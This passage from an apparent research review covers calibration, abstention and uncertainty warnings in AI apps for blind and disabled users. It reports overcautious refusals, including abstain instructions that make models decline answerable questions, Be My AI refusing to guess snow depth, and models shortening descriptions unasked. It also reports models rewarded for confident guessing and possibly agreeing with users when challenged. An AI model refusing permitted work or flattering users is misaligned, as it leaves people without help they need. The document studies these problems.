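| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For every 100 questions, the check stopped GPT-5 from giving about 30 wrong answers and about 7 right ones. This is worthwhile if the answers are medication doses. But a quarter of the answers GPT-5 still gave were wrong, because it had made a similar mistake twice. The questions involved no photos, and newer models have since replaced all four that were tested.

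### How to calculate calibration error

Researchers usually summarise calibration as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose an app reads 100 medicine labels with these invented results:

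| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 10 points | 6.0 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 55% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5 points | 0.5 |

The last column adds up to 11 points, so the ECE is 0.11. A perfectly calibrated app would score 0.

Confidence scores can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, two apps might each read 80 of 100 labels correctly. The first gives every reading 80% confidence, so its ECE is zero, but its scores don't show which 20 readings are wrong. The second gives its 80 correct readings 95% confidence and its 20 wrong ones 60%. Its ECE is much worse, at 0.16, but its developer could remove every error by withholding all readings below 90% confidence.

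A different measure, AUROC, captures this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first app scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second scores a perfect 1. The 75 to 78% that Steyvers and colleagues found for models' internal probabilities is an AUROC.

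Poor separation is harder to fix than poor calibration. If an app is consistently right 85% of the time when it reports 95%, its developer can replace the 95% with 85%. This kind of adjustment can't help an app that gives every answer the same score, because the scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A company that advertises "calibrated confidence" should therefore publish measures of both calibration and separation.

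### Why training rewards a confident guess

Students who don't know an answer lose nothing by guessing if a wrong answer and a blank both score zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that language models are in the same position. Most of the team worked at OpenAI.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. If a birthday is missing from the training data, the model can still produce a plausible date. The share of facts that appear only once in the data can be used to estimate how much is missing. So if a fifth of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

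Any pretrained model can also be used to judge whether a statement is valid, by accepting statements to which it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging. A model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones will therefore also write false ones.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but developers compare models on benchmarks that discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks the team examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth might score it lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

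The 2026 paper shows how much scoring by accuracy alone can distort a comparison. On the same factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and declined the rest. o4-mini is ahead on accuracy, but if each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

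Human feedback can add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so a model can get a higher reward for making up something plausible than for saying it doesn't know.

### Objections to the incentive explanation

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) blames the design of language models instead. It argues that a model cannot detect when it lacks grounds for an answer, so rewarding abstention only teaches it another pattern of words. The double-answer check is evidence against the strong version of this claim, because inconsistency between the answers exposed many errors.

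Another objection is that the theory doesn't show how much improving the scoring would help. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate the two in experiments.

Some researchers also think hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. This is correct, but such a system would not help someone trying to identify an unfamiliar packet.

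Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how a test will score errors, for example that a wrong answer loses three points, so it should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. In their 2026 tests, the four large models abstained more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of three and nine points, every model tested without the consistency check scored lower than it would have by never answering.

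Smaller models may hardly respond to the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. With a required confidence of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. A developer who added the instruction could easily conclude that the model was weighing its confidence, when it was mostly reacting to the wording.

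Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model, using software that adjusted the P(True) score to match measured accuracy and withheld any answer that scored below the threshold. This guarantees that a stricter threshold never produces more answers. But when Moon made the adjustment using one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse at the 75% threshold than the simple "I abstain" line. An app for blind users would probably need an adjustment based on its own users' photos and questions.

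### Whether stated confidence follows the reasoning

Vision-language models often write out their reasoning before answering. A model may write "Wait, I should recheck" several times, reach a wrong answer and still report a confidence of 9 out of 10. Yang, Han and colleagues tested how much stated confidence depends on this written reasoning in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (September 2026). They mainly used two small versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model, on maths problems with pictures.

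When the researchers replaced the smaller model's description of the picture with a different one, its confidence hardly changed in about 40% of comparisons. It was more confident when they hid all the reasoning than when they hid three-quarters of it. They also measured its confidence just before and after remarks such as "wait". It changed by no more than 2 points out of 100 in 78.5% of cases and didn't systematically fall.

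They then tested a version that other researchers had trained to give better-calibrated confidence. Across ten benchmarks, its average ECE was 0.116, down from 0.432 for the original, and its AUROC was 0.764, up from 0.537. Yet its confidence depended even less on its description of the picture and hardly changed in 82 to 90% of comparisons.

One possible explanation is that the model had learned how often it succeeds at each kind of question but did not assess the particular answer. This would be a serious weakness in a label reader, which might report the same confidence for a sharp photo and a blurred one. Yang and colleagues cite separate research in which vision-language models' confidence did not change when the image got worse.

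Still, users would benefit from the higher AUROC whatever its cause. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so a model that ignores that text may still be using the picture. The researchers tested only a few small models, mostly on maths.

### Training confidence on medical images

Senoglu and colleagues tried to make a model's confidence depend on the image. In June 2026, they reported results for two small models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. They made four versions of each training question by combining either the real image or a black one with either the original answer options or altered ones. The model answered each version ten times, and the share it got right became the target for its stated confidence. For example, if blacking out an X-ray cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 40%, the training would push its confidence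 down by about the same amount.

The table shows results for one of the models, MedGemma-4B, which the researchers trained on questions from OmniMedVQA. The other two tests were new to it.

| Test | Accuracy after training | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 81% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.628 → 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 46% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.533 → 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 23% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.486 → 0.514 |

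On the familiar test, the trained model separated right from wrong answers very well, even though its ECE got slightly worse. On the hardest test, its ECE improved greatly, but its AUROC stayed close to 0.5. Training had lowered the model's confidence overall, but its confidence on that test still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. If a company published only the ECE, the result on the hardest test would look like a success.

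These results suggest that training can produce a useful signal of when a model is likely to be wrong on the kinds of questions it was trained on, but that the signal weakens quickly on other kinds. Photos of household products also differ from medical scans, and a blind user rarely provides a list of possible answers.

### The 2024 abstention experiments

*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether six models would abstain when they couldn't answer blind people's questions. Each model received 600 photos and questions from the VizWiz collection. Crowd workers had marked 230 of the questions (38%) as unanswerable, often because the photo was blurred or missed the object. The models answered once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to abstain if a question was unanswerable. The table covers four of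 the six models.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | After instruction | Refusals that were justified | After instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 82% | 88% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 42% | 84% | 70% | 64% |
| Gemini | 14% | 51% | 78% | 65% |
| LLaVA | 14% | 74% | 80% | 70% |

By default, Gemini and LLaVA tried to answer most questions that had no answer in the photo. The instruction helped a great deal, but it also made the models refuse more answerable questions. GPT-4V, the most cautious model, refused more than a third of these, up from roughly a quarter.

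Some of these mistakes may be disagreements about what counts as answerable. People experienced in describing images for blind users answered 99 of the 230 "unanswerable" questions. Huh and colleagues also counted a response as a refusal if it contained any admission of failure, even if the model then guessed. All these models are now obsolete, but VisionPal's GPT-4o still abstained at the wrong times in late 2024.

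### When an app should answer

Even with a good confidence signal, a developer has to decide how much confidence is enough. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right, *b* the benefit of a right answer, *c* the cost when the user accepts a wrong one, and *d* the chance that the user catches an error. If the app declines, the user gains and loses nothing. The expected value of answering is then:

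*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *c*

The app should answer when this is above zero. Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > (1 − *d*)*c* ÷ (*b* + (1 − *d*)*c*)

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) derives the same rule for when nobody catches errors. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, a system should answer only when its confidence is at least 80%.

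Suppose an error the user accepts does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good (*c* = 9*b*). For a user who catches no errors (*d* = 0), the threshold is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%. For one who catches half of them (*d* = 0.5), it is 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 82%. For one who catches nine in ten (*d* = 0.9), it is 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or about 47%. If the app's confidence in a label is 85%, it should read the label to someone who catches half the errors but not to someone who catches none.

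The formula leaves out the burden that a refusal usually puts on the user, who may have to take more photos, wait for help or go without the information. If that burden is as large as the benefit of a right answer, the threshold for the user who catches no errors falls from 90% to 80%. Checking an answer also takes time, even when the answer is right.

It also assumes that *d* is the same for every error, but a wrong dose is much harder to catch than an absurd product name. If the answers with the lowest model confidence are also the hardest for users to check, using an average value of *d* sets the threshold too low for those answers. The harm from an error also varies, and the app may lack the information to estimate it.

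The calculation also needs a calibrated *p*. With a 90% threshold, an app that reports 95% confidence but is right only 85% of the time will answer when it should stay silent. An app could also give a partial answer, reading out the brand name and asking for another photo of the dose.

Overclaiming can also lower *d*. If users who used to catch half the errors believe an advert and stop checking, the threshold in this example rises from 82% to 90%. The company should then make its app decline more often, although frequent refusals would make the advert harder to believe.

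## How should a model tell a dependent user that it may be wrong?

A warning is probably most useful when it names the doubtful detail and gives the user a check they can do, such as "I can't read the dose because the photo is blurred. Hold the phone further away and try again." General warnings make people trust AI less but don't seem to help them decide when to rely on it. Only some of the evidence comes from disabled people, and most experiments compare just a few kinds of warning.

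### What each warning asks of the user

Suppose a blind person photographs a medicine box and the model is unsure of the dose. The table shows seven ways an app could warn them, with invented wording.

| Type of warning | Example | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes." | Guess which answers need checking |
| Hedged wording | "It's probably 50 mg." | Judge how much doubt "probably" expresses |
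| Number | "50 mg, 70% confident." | Decide whether 70% is enough |
| Several answers | "Two models read 50 mg and one read 15 mg." | Listen for longer and compare the answers |
| Named cause | "The dose is blurred." | Work out how to get around the problem |
| Request for a new photo | "Move the phone back and try again." | Aim the camera again |
| Handover to a person | "I can't read the dose. Shall I call a volunteer?" | Wait, and let someone else see the box |

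Disclaimers, hedged wording, confidence scores and sets of conflicting answers all leave the user to decide what to do next, so these warnings help only if the user can check the answer. An app can also combine warnings. For example, it can say that the photo is blurry, ask for another and offer to connect the user with a volunteer if the second photo fails too.

### Disclaimers and longer warnings

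ChatGPT and Gemini display a permanent warning such as "AI can make mistakes". In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more detailed warning works better. Of their 500 US participants, 116 saw only the permanent warning, at the bottom of a simulated health chat. The other 384 first read a series of cards about the risks of language models, each with an example of a bad answer to a health question. Everyone then saw the same five conversations, on subjects such as arthritis and loneliness.

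Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the standing line and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. But the cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use AI. Their confidence score was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

The experiment didn't measure whether anyone caught an error, so we can't tell whether the lower trust led to better decisions. It also had no group without a warning, so it can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect.

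Among participants who knew more about AI, those who read the cards were more confident about when to rely on it. Participants with less knowledge of AI trusted it less after reading the cards, but were no more confident about when to use it. Some of that drop was probably a useful correction, because without the cards they had trusted AI more than better-informed people did. Participants who disliked effortful thinking felt less confident with the cards than with the standing line.

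The cards also shifted people's preferences from chatbots towards web search for medical questions and advice on living with an impairment. For emotional companionship, people preferred chatbots to search whether or not they had read the cards. A warning may therefore have little effect on a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night.

Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of 127 papers on frightening messages, which found that such messages worked better when they also explained how to respond to the risk. The warning "AI can make mistakes" doesn't explain how to respond, while "Ask your pharmacist to confirm the dose" gives the user a step they can take when the pharmacy is open.

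### How people interpret hedges

People already use chatbots by reading or listening to language, so words are a natural way to express doubt, as *U-Lens* (2026) points out. The choice of words matters a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
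| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

If a model is 60% confident and writes "most likely", the phrase is accurate, but these results suggest people would rely on the answer about as often as if it had written "I am sure". "Pretty sure" and "fairly sure" mean much the same to most English speakers, yet people relied on them at rates 16 percentage points apart. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, because the published rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Developers would still do better to choose a few phrases and test how their users interpret them than to leave the wording to the model.

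*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. "There is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective, perhaps because it sounds like a legal notice.

A hedge also has to reflect real doubt. Steyvers and colleagues found that participants were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' hidden probabilities were. They suggest matching the wording of each answer to the model's internal confidence. Models often don't do this unless a developer makes them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models hedged little because they favoured decisive answers. In another study it cites, models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of quality.

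*Playing telephone with generative models* (2025) tested chart descriptions from two models, and neither model mentioned any uncertainty by default. When the researcher later asked about uncertainty, Claude listed several doubts, all about things it had earlier stated with high certainty. A blind user would have learned of those doubts only if they had thought to ask.

### Scores for answers, steps and words

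Showing people more detail about a model's uncertainty doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Villavicencio and colleagues asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and showed them answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words with the highest uncertainty. Participants could check the answers by searching the web or following links.

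The shading made people agree with the AI more often. The single score and the step scores didn't, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the step scores also checked less themselves, perhaps because the scores made it look as though someone had already checked. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

A blind person can't see red shading that marks doubtful words, and a screen reader that announced a confidence score for every word would be unbearable. Shading would be easier to add to captions, but deaf readers may then trust the unshaded words too much. In a clinic, an app could instead ask the doctor, "Did you say fifteen or fifty?", because the doctor can answer in a second and the patient may have no way to work it out.

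Citations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes research in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer.

A score works better when it comes from a check against the image. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that answer a question about an image and explain their answer. The first score comes from turning each visual detail in the explanation into a yes-or-no question, which GPT-4o checks against the image. The second measures how well the explanation rules out other answers. The final score is the product of the two.

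In one example, a model labeled a photo as taken at noon when the right answer was afternoon. Its explanation mentioned a clock without giving the time, and shadows that supposedly showed the sun at its highest point. The explanation scored 0.50 for accurate details and 0.57 for ruling out alternatives, for a combined score of about 0.29, which is low enough to make a user suspicious.

The researchers then showed people questions, answers and explanations but hid the images. Half the answers were wrong. The table gives results for multiple-choice questions about photos, and its first column of figures excludes "unsure" judgements.

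| Shown with the answer | Judgements that were right | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| Explanation and a random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Explanation and the combined score | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |
| Explanation and a list of details the check did or didn't confirm | 68.6% | 45.3% | 11.3% |

In this experiment, the random score cut the share of wrong answers that people accepted by 10 percentage points, about two-thirds of the improvement from the real score. It made people more suspicious of every answer, so they also rejected more right ones. A company that published only the fall in accepted errors could make a worthless score look effective.

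The list of details also worked better than a number based on the same check. With the number, people made the right judgement 62.9% of the time and accepted 58.7% of wrong answers. A user who hears "I couldn't confirm the time on the clock" knows what to doubt. But people did slightly worse when they saw a list of the other plausible answers instead of the score for ruling out alternatives.

Even with the combined score, people accepted almost half of the wrong answers. The participants were online workers in the United States with university degrees, and the recruitment criteria didn't mention eyesight, so most were probably sighted. He et al. leave testing with blind people to future work. Blind users might do better because they know how such apps fail and may be holding the object, or worse if they have to listen to the explanation and the score while doing something else.

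### Nine descriptions instead of one

The best direct evidence from blind people comes from *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025), which tested whether people notice more errors when they can compare several descriptions of the same image.

Chen and colleagues describe 2017 work by MacLeod and colleagues, which found that blind people tended to assume automatic captions were correct. The captions in that work stated the model's confidence with phrases such as "there's a small chance I could be wrong" or "there's a 20% chance I could be wrong". This suited the short captions of the time. A modern description can run to a paragraph, and a single confidence estimate can't show that "a bar chart" is right but the price on it is wrong.

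Chen and colleagues recruited 15 people who regularly used AI image descriptions, nine of them totally blind and six with some light perception. The researchers chose nine difficult images: three that models tend to misread, such as maps and graphs, three of poor quality, and three that called for an opinion, such as one on a room's decor. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each described every image three times.

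Each participant heard a single description for three of the images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and a combined version that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written from the nine for the remaining three. One part of this version merged the descriptions and included the alternatives, as in "a marble or glass or wood top". The other part summarised where the models' descriptions matched and differed, and which details came from only one model. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable.

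| | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged claims | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| Correct flags | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False flags | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

(The remaining flags concerned matters of opinion or were irrelevant.)

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined version as with a single description. Counting only correct and false flags, the share that were correct also rose from 78% to 88%, so participants weren't just becoming suspicious of everything.

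However, nine descriptions are likely to contain more mistakes than one, so someone could flag five times as many errors and still miss the same share of them. The 4.9-fold increase therefore doesn't show that people became 4.9 times better at detecting errors.

All nine images were also difficult, so lower trust was probably appropriate, but the study can't show that trust falls only when it should. With a clear photo of a cereal box, the nine descriptions might agree and trust might stay high, or participants might focus on trivial differences and doubt a correct answer. Testing this would require easy images as well as hard ones.

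Participants' reasons also show that a single description offers poor clues to its own reliability. Of the 24 claims they flagged, they doubted 13 because the description lacked detail and five because it sounded unsure. One participant considered a description of a graph very reliable because it didn't use words like "perhaps", though it was among those with the most factual errors. Users who compare models may therefore trust one that honestly hedges less than one that never expresses doubt.

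When participants had several descriptions, they based about 95% of their flags on differences between the descriptions. Such differences are a better clue, but they can still mislead. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the descriptions mentioned it. An app should make clear whether descriptions contradict each other or some only leave a detail out.

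Eleven of the 15 participants liked the summary best, and 13 said the full list contained too much information. They disagreed about how to show support for each claim. Five preferred to hear how many times each model had made it, four preferred percentages, four wanted no indicator, and two preferred phrases such as "moderately supported", which others found ambiguous or confusing. A percentage could also mislead, because it measures agreement among the descriptions. A user who hears "50 mg (67%)" could easily think the dose has a 67% chance of being right, so "six of the nine descriptions" is clearer.

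Comparing answers can also help people learn which model to trust. One participant noted that two models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or round, which someone holding it could check by touch. They said they would then have less trust in the model that got the shape wrong. This is reasonable, but getting the shape right is only weak evidence that a model can read small print.

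*Beyond Being Accurate* describes ImageExplorer, a system that lets blind people explore a picture by touch, in layers. It left them more sceptical of AI errors than captions did.

### Useful causes, better photos and real handovers

Participants in the VisionPal diary study wanted neutral, factual language. One called the phrase "warm setting" "manipulative" because she thought an app shouldn't tell her how to feel. Participants also wanted the app to state uncertainty plainly. One suggested, "I can't be too sure, but based on what I see, this is probably..." Another preferred a best guess with caveats to no answer.

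Too much caution can make an app useless for harmless questions. In *Say It My Way*, a study of 11 blind people using Be My AI, the app tended to avoid estimating measurements, even when one participant asked it to guess how deep the snow was. A rough estimate, labeled as a guess, would have been more helpful than none.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues propose their own wording but haven't tested it. In one example, the app is "moderately confident" that some fruit is ripe and tells the user to check its softness and smell. This is a good warning because a blind person can do both. Another example identifies a chocolate cake and tells the user to check the nutritional label for allergens. That isn't much help to someone who may have asked the app because they can't read the label.

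Advice about photos has to be just as practical. Be My AI gave general tips such as "ensure the room is well-lit" and "hold the camera steady", which won't help if the text is on the other side of the box. One of its users wanted instructions like the iPhone camera's "tilt left" and "tilt right". VisionPal's users wanted an app to detect an upside-down receipt and tell them to turn it while keeping the phone still.

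In the Be My AI diaries, when a photo was unreadable or lacked the necessary information, taking more photos solved the problem in 66% of cases, which is a good reason to ask for another. But one participant photographed a bottle from many angles and distances, even asked the AI how to improve the picture, and never got a clear one. After two or three failures, the app should stop asking for photos and offer something else.

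A handover is useful only if the user reaches someone. Another message that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues propose includes "Please consult a specialist", which leaves the user to find one. An app could instead offer to connect the user to a volunteer and, with the user's permission, pass on the photo and question so they don't have to start again.

### What too many warnings cost

In the Be My AI diaries, participants typically entered 10 words per conversation and heard 160. That is about a minute of listening at an ordinary speaking speed, though many screen-reader users listen much faster. If an app added a 15-word warning to every answer, someone who asked 20 questions a day would hear 300 extra words. They would probably soon learn to ignore the warnings, even on answers about their medication.

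Participants often wanted much shorter answers, especially when they were in a hurry. One who was getting ready to go out wanted to know whether his clothes had a stain, and "No stain, it's good to go" would have been enough. Others wanted a yes or no about whether a park bench was empty or a bag contained broccoli.

An app can shorten an answer and still mark it as uncertain. "Probably no stain" is only one word longer than "No stain". Because the app can't always detect when the stakes are low, a setting for short answers should remove descriptions of the background before it removes a warning about the ingredients.

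The user should also decide how much to leave out. When the researcher in *Playing telephone with generative models* asked two models to describe a chart for someone who was blind, both omitted significant information. The reason given in their responses was that it is best practice to keep such text short, though nobody had asked for a short description.

If an app warns only about doubtful answers, users get fewer warnings and have more reason to notice each one. But they may also treat every answer without a warning as safe, so a confident error does more damage than it would if they expected to check everything. Selective warnings therefore require a good measure of the model's confidence.

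Users can also question an answer, but a model's reply to "Are you sure?" is weak evidence. When Be My AI read the price of a dog bed as $699.90, one participant asked whether it actually said $69.99. The app gave correct information after challenges like this, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had reanalyzed the photo or simply agreed with the user.

### Cognitive disability, aphasia, anxiety and psychosis

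None of these experiments were designed to test warnings on people with intellectual disabilities, aphasia, anxiety or psychosis. The closest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who found that longer warnings left people who dislike effortful thinking less confident about when to use AI. Disliking effortful thinking isn't a disability, so developers can't assume the result applies to these groups. The suggestions below are mostly inferences from how these conditions affect communication, and developers would need to test them with people who have them.

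Plain-language advice on explaining risk generally favours short sentences, familiar words, counts such as "3 out of 10" and a clear action. Suppose an app is reading the label on a box of tablets. "I am 70% confident that the dose is 50 mg" goes against most of this advice, and someone with an intellectual disability might mistake the 70 for the dose. "I can't read the number. Ask Sam to look at the box" is easier to follow, if Sam is someone the user has chosen. The app shouldn't tell the user to skip the tablet, because missing a dose can also be dangerous. It also shouldn't contact Sam without permission, since many people use these tools to depend less on others.

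A person with aphasia might hear "I'm not sure, but it looks like fifty milligrams" and understand only "fifty milligrams". Leaving out a doubtful dose would be safer. Showing a few written words and a picture alongside the speech might also help. A button that sends a message might help too, because someone who struggles to find words may not be able to explain the problem over the phone. Aphasia affects language and not intelligence, so the model's wording should be simple but not childish.

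People with anxiety may get less information when they most want it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a 2025 study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the user's wording was anxious or the situation was severe. Leaving out the risk can prevent someone from making a sensible decision, even if it seems kind. But a person who worries about their health may hear "95% likely to be harmless" and think only about the other 5%. If they have OCD and keep asking for reassurance, a slightly different percentage each time could make things worse. It might be better for the app to give the figure once, explain when to see a doctor, and not recalculate the figure on request.

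For someone with psychosis, a hedge in the wrong place could do harm. If a user asks whether the neighbours are sending them messages through the television, replying "I can't be certain, but probably not" treats the idea as a real possibility. The model can admit that it doesn't know what the user is experiencing without suggesting that the messages might be real. A permanent disclaimer that the model can be wrong may also backfire, because it gives someone losing touch with reality a reason to dismiss a correct suggestion to get help. Psychiatrists and people who have experienced psychosis should help write and test these replies, and the app needs a quick way for users to reach a person when a reply isn't enough.

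## How can a tool be tested for the people who will depend on it?

A good test starts with tasks that the intended users help choose and continues for as long as the tool is on sale. Testers collect real photos, recordings or messages, score errors by the harm they could do, check whether the tool's confidence matches its accuracy for each group, and watch people use it. Simulated users can expose many faults cheaply, but they can't show whether a real person would notice an error.

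### From users' tasks to a score

Developers tend to test whatever is easiest to score, so the first step is to ask users what they need. Before testing any models, Garg and colleagues surveyed blind people about how they identify products. They tried the survey on two groups of ten people and dropped or reworded confusing questions before sending out the final version. Respondents said the most common error was missing information, such as a brand name or the ingredients, which a test that checked only for false statements would not have detected.

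Next, testers need real inputs. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) tested three health chatbots that people in India, Kenya and South Africa use on WhatsApp. Most of these users do not speak English as a first language. Local staff studied samples of past conversations and found that users in India mixed Hindi with English, misspelled the names of painkillers, and sometimes knew their long-term medicines only by colour and shape. A developer writing test questions without these samples would probably have used the correct drug names.

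Testers should also keep the inputs that look useless, such as a photo of the wrong side of a box. Removing them makes the test easier than everyday use.

The third step is to score errors by their consequences. Suppose two apps each read 1,000 labels, with these invented results:

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless errors, such as the wrong box colour | 30 | 10 |
| Inconvenient errors, such as the wrong flavour | 9 | 9 |
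| Dangerous errors, such as the wrong dose | 1 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 97.5% |

App B is more accurate but makes six times as many dangerous errors. It is better for a developer to set a limit on dangerous errors before the test begins and publish the counts than to combine the rows into one weighted score, because few buyers would examine the weights that determine it. Users should help sort the errors, because a wrong flavour can be dangerous to someone with an allergy.

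### How an average hides the worst-served users

In the product-photo tests, the best model was right about 98% of the time on clear photos and 75% on flawed ones. A user half of whose photos are flawed would therefore get:

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 75% = 86.5%

Someone with a steady hand, who takes one flawed photo in ten, would get correct answers for 95.7% of their photos, while someone with a tremor, who takes nine flawed photos in ten, would get them for 77.3%. If an app had nine steady users for every one with a tremor, and they all used it equally often, the company could report an average of 94% even though users with a tremor would get wrong answers for almost one photo in four.

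A company can avoid this by working out accuracy for each tester and publishing the range, including the results for the worst-served tenth.

Confidence scores can hide the same problem. Suppose a speech recogniser transcribes 1,000 phrases, each with 90% confidence. It correctly transcribes 750 of the 800 phrases spoken by people with typical speech (94%) and 150 of the 200 spoken by people with dysarthria (75%). Overall, it is right on 900 of the 1,000 phrases, so its expected calibration error, the usual summary of the gap between confidence and accuracy, is zero. But for people with dysarthria, the chance of an error is 25%, while the stated confidence implies 10%.

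Testers therefore need to measure calibration separately for each group, which takes a lot of data. If the recogniser had been tested on only 40 phrases and got 30 right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from about 59% to 87%. The testers would know that 90% was too high but not by how much.

The problem is also awkward to fix, because an app can adjust its confidence for people with dysarthria only if it can identify them. Many users won't want to disclose a disability. An app that learns from each user's corrections might work better, provided users notice the errors.

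### Measuring what people do with the answers

Accuracy and calibration describe the tool. To find out whether people rely on it appropriately, testers have to give them tasks with known answers and record what they do with each answer the tool gives. There are four possible outcomes. The table shows invented results for an app before and after its developer switches to a better model.

| Outcome, per 1,000 answers | Old model | New model |
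|---|---|---|
| Right, and the user accepts it | 810 | 931 |
| Right, but the user rejects it | 90 | 19 |
| Wrong, and the user catches it | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong, but the user accepts it | 30 | 40 |

Several measures follow from these counts:

- **Appropriate reliance** is the share of all answers that users rightly accept or rightly reject. It rises from 88% to 94.1%.
- **Under-reliance** is the share of right answers that users reject. It falls from 10% to 2%.
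- **Over-reliance** is the share of wrong answers that users accept. It rises from 30% to 80%.
- **The undetected-error rate** is the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted. It rises from 3% to 4%.

The new model makes half as many errors, but users have stopped checking, so more errors get through. To keep undetected errors to 30 or fewer, users would have to catch at least 20 of the new model's 50 errors, or 40%.

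This doesn't necessarily make the new model worse. Users get 121 more right answers and 10 more undetected errors, which is a net benefit unless an undetected error does more than about 12 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The change is probably worthwhile when the user is asking about soup, but not about prescriptions. A company that published only accuracy, or only appropriate reliance, would never have to weigh the added right answers against the added errors.

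These measures are hard to take accurately in a laboratory. If half the answers in a test are wrong, participants soon become suspicious. But if the test uses a realistic error rate of 5%, a participant will hear only about two errors in 40 answers. Habits also take time to form, so an hour-long session won't show whether people stop checking after a month. A longer test at home would be better, with harmless products or dummy medicine boxes so that nobody takes the wrong medicine.

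### What a small test can and can't show

Suppose a tool has no failures in 300 trials. Its true failure rate could still be close to 1%. The highest rate *p* that is compatible with *n* successes in a row, at 95% confidence, comes from:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 trials, *p* is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation, so 30 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes 3,000.

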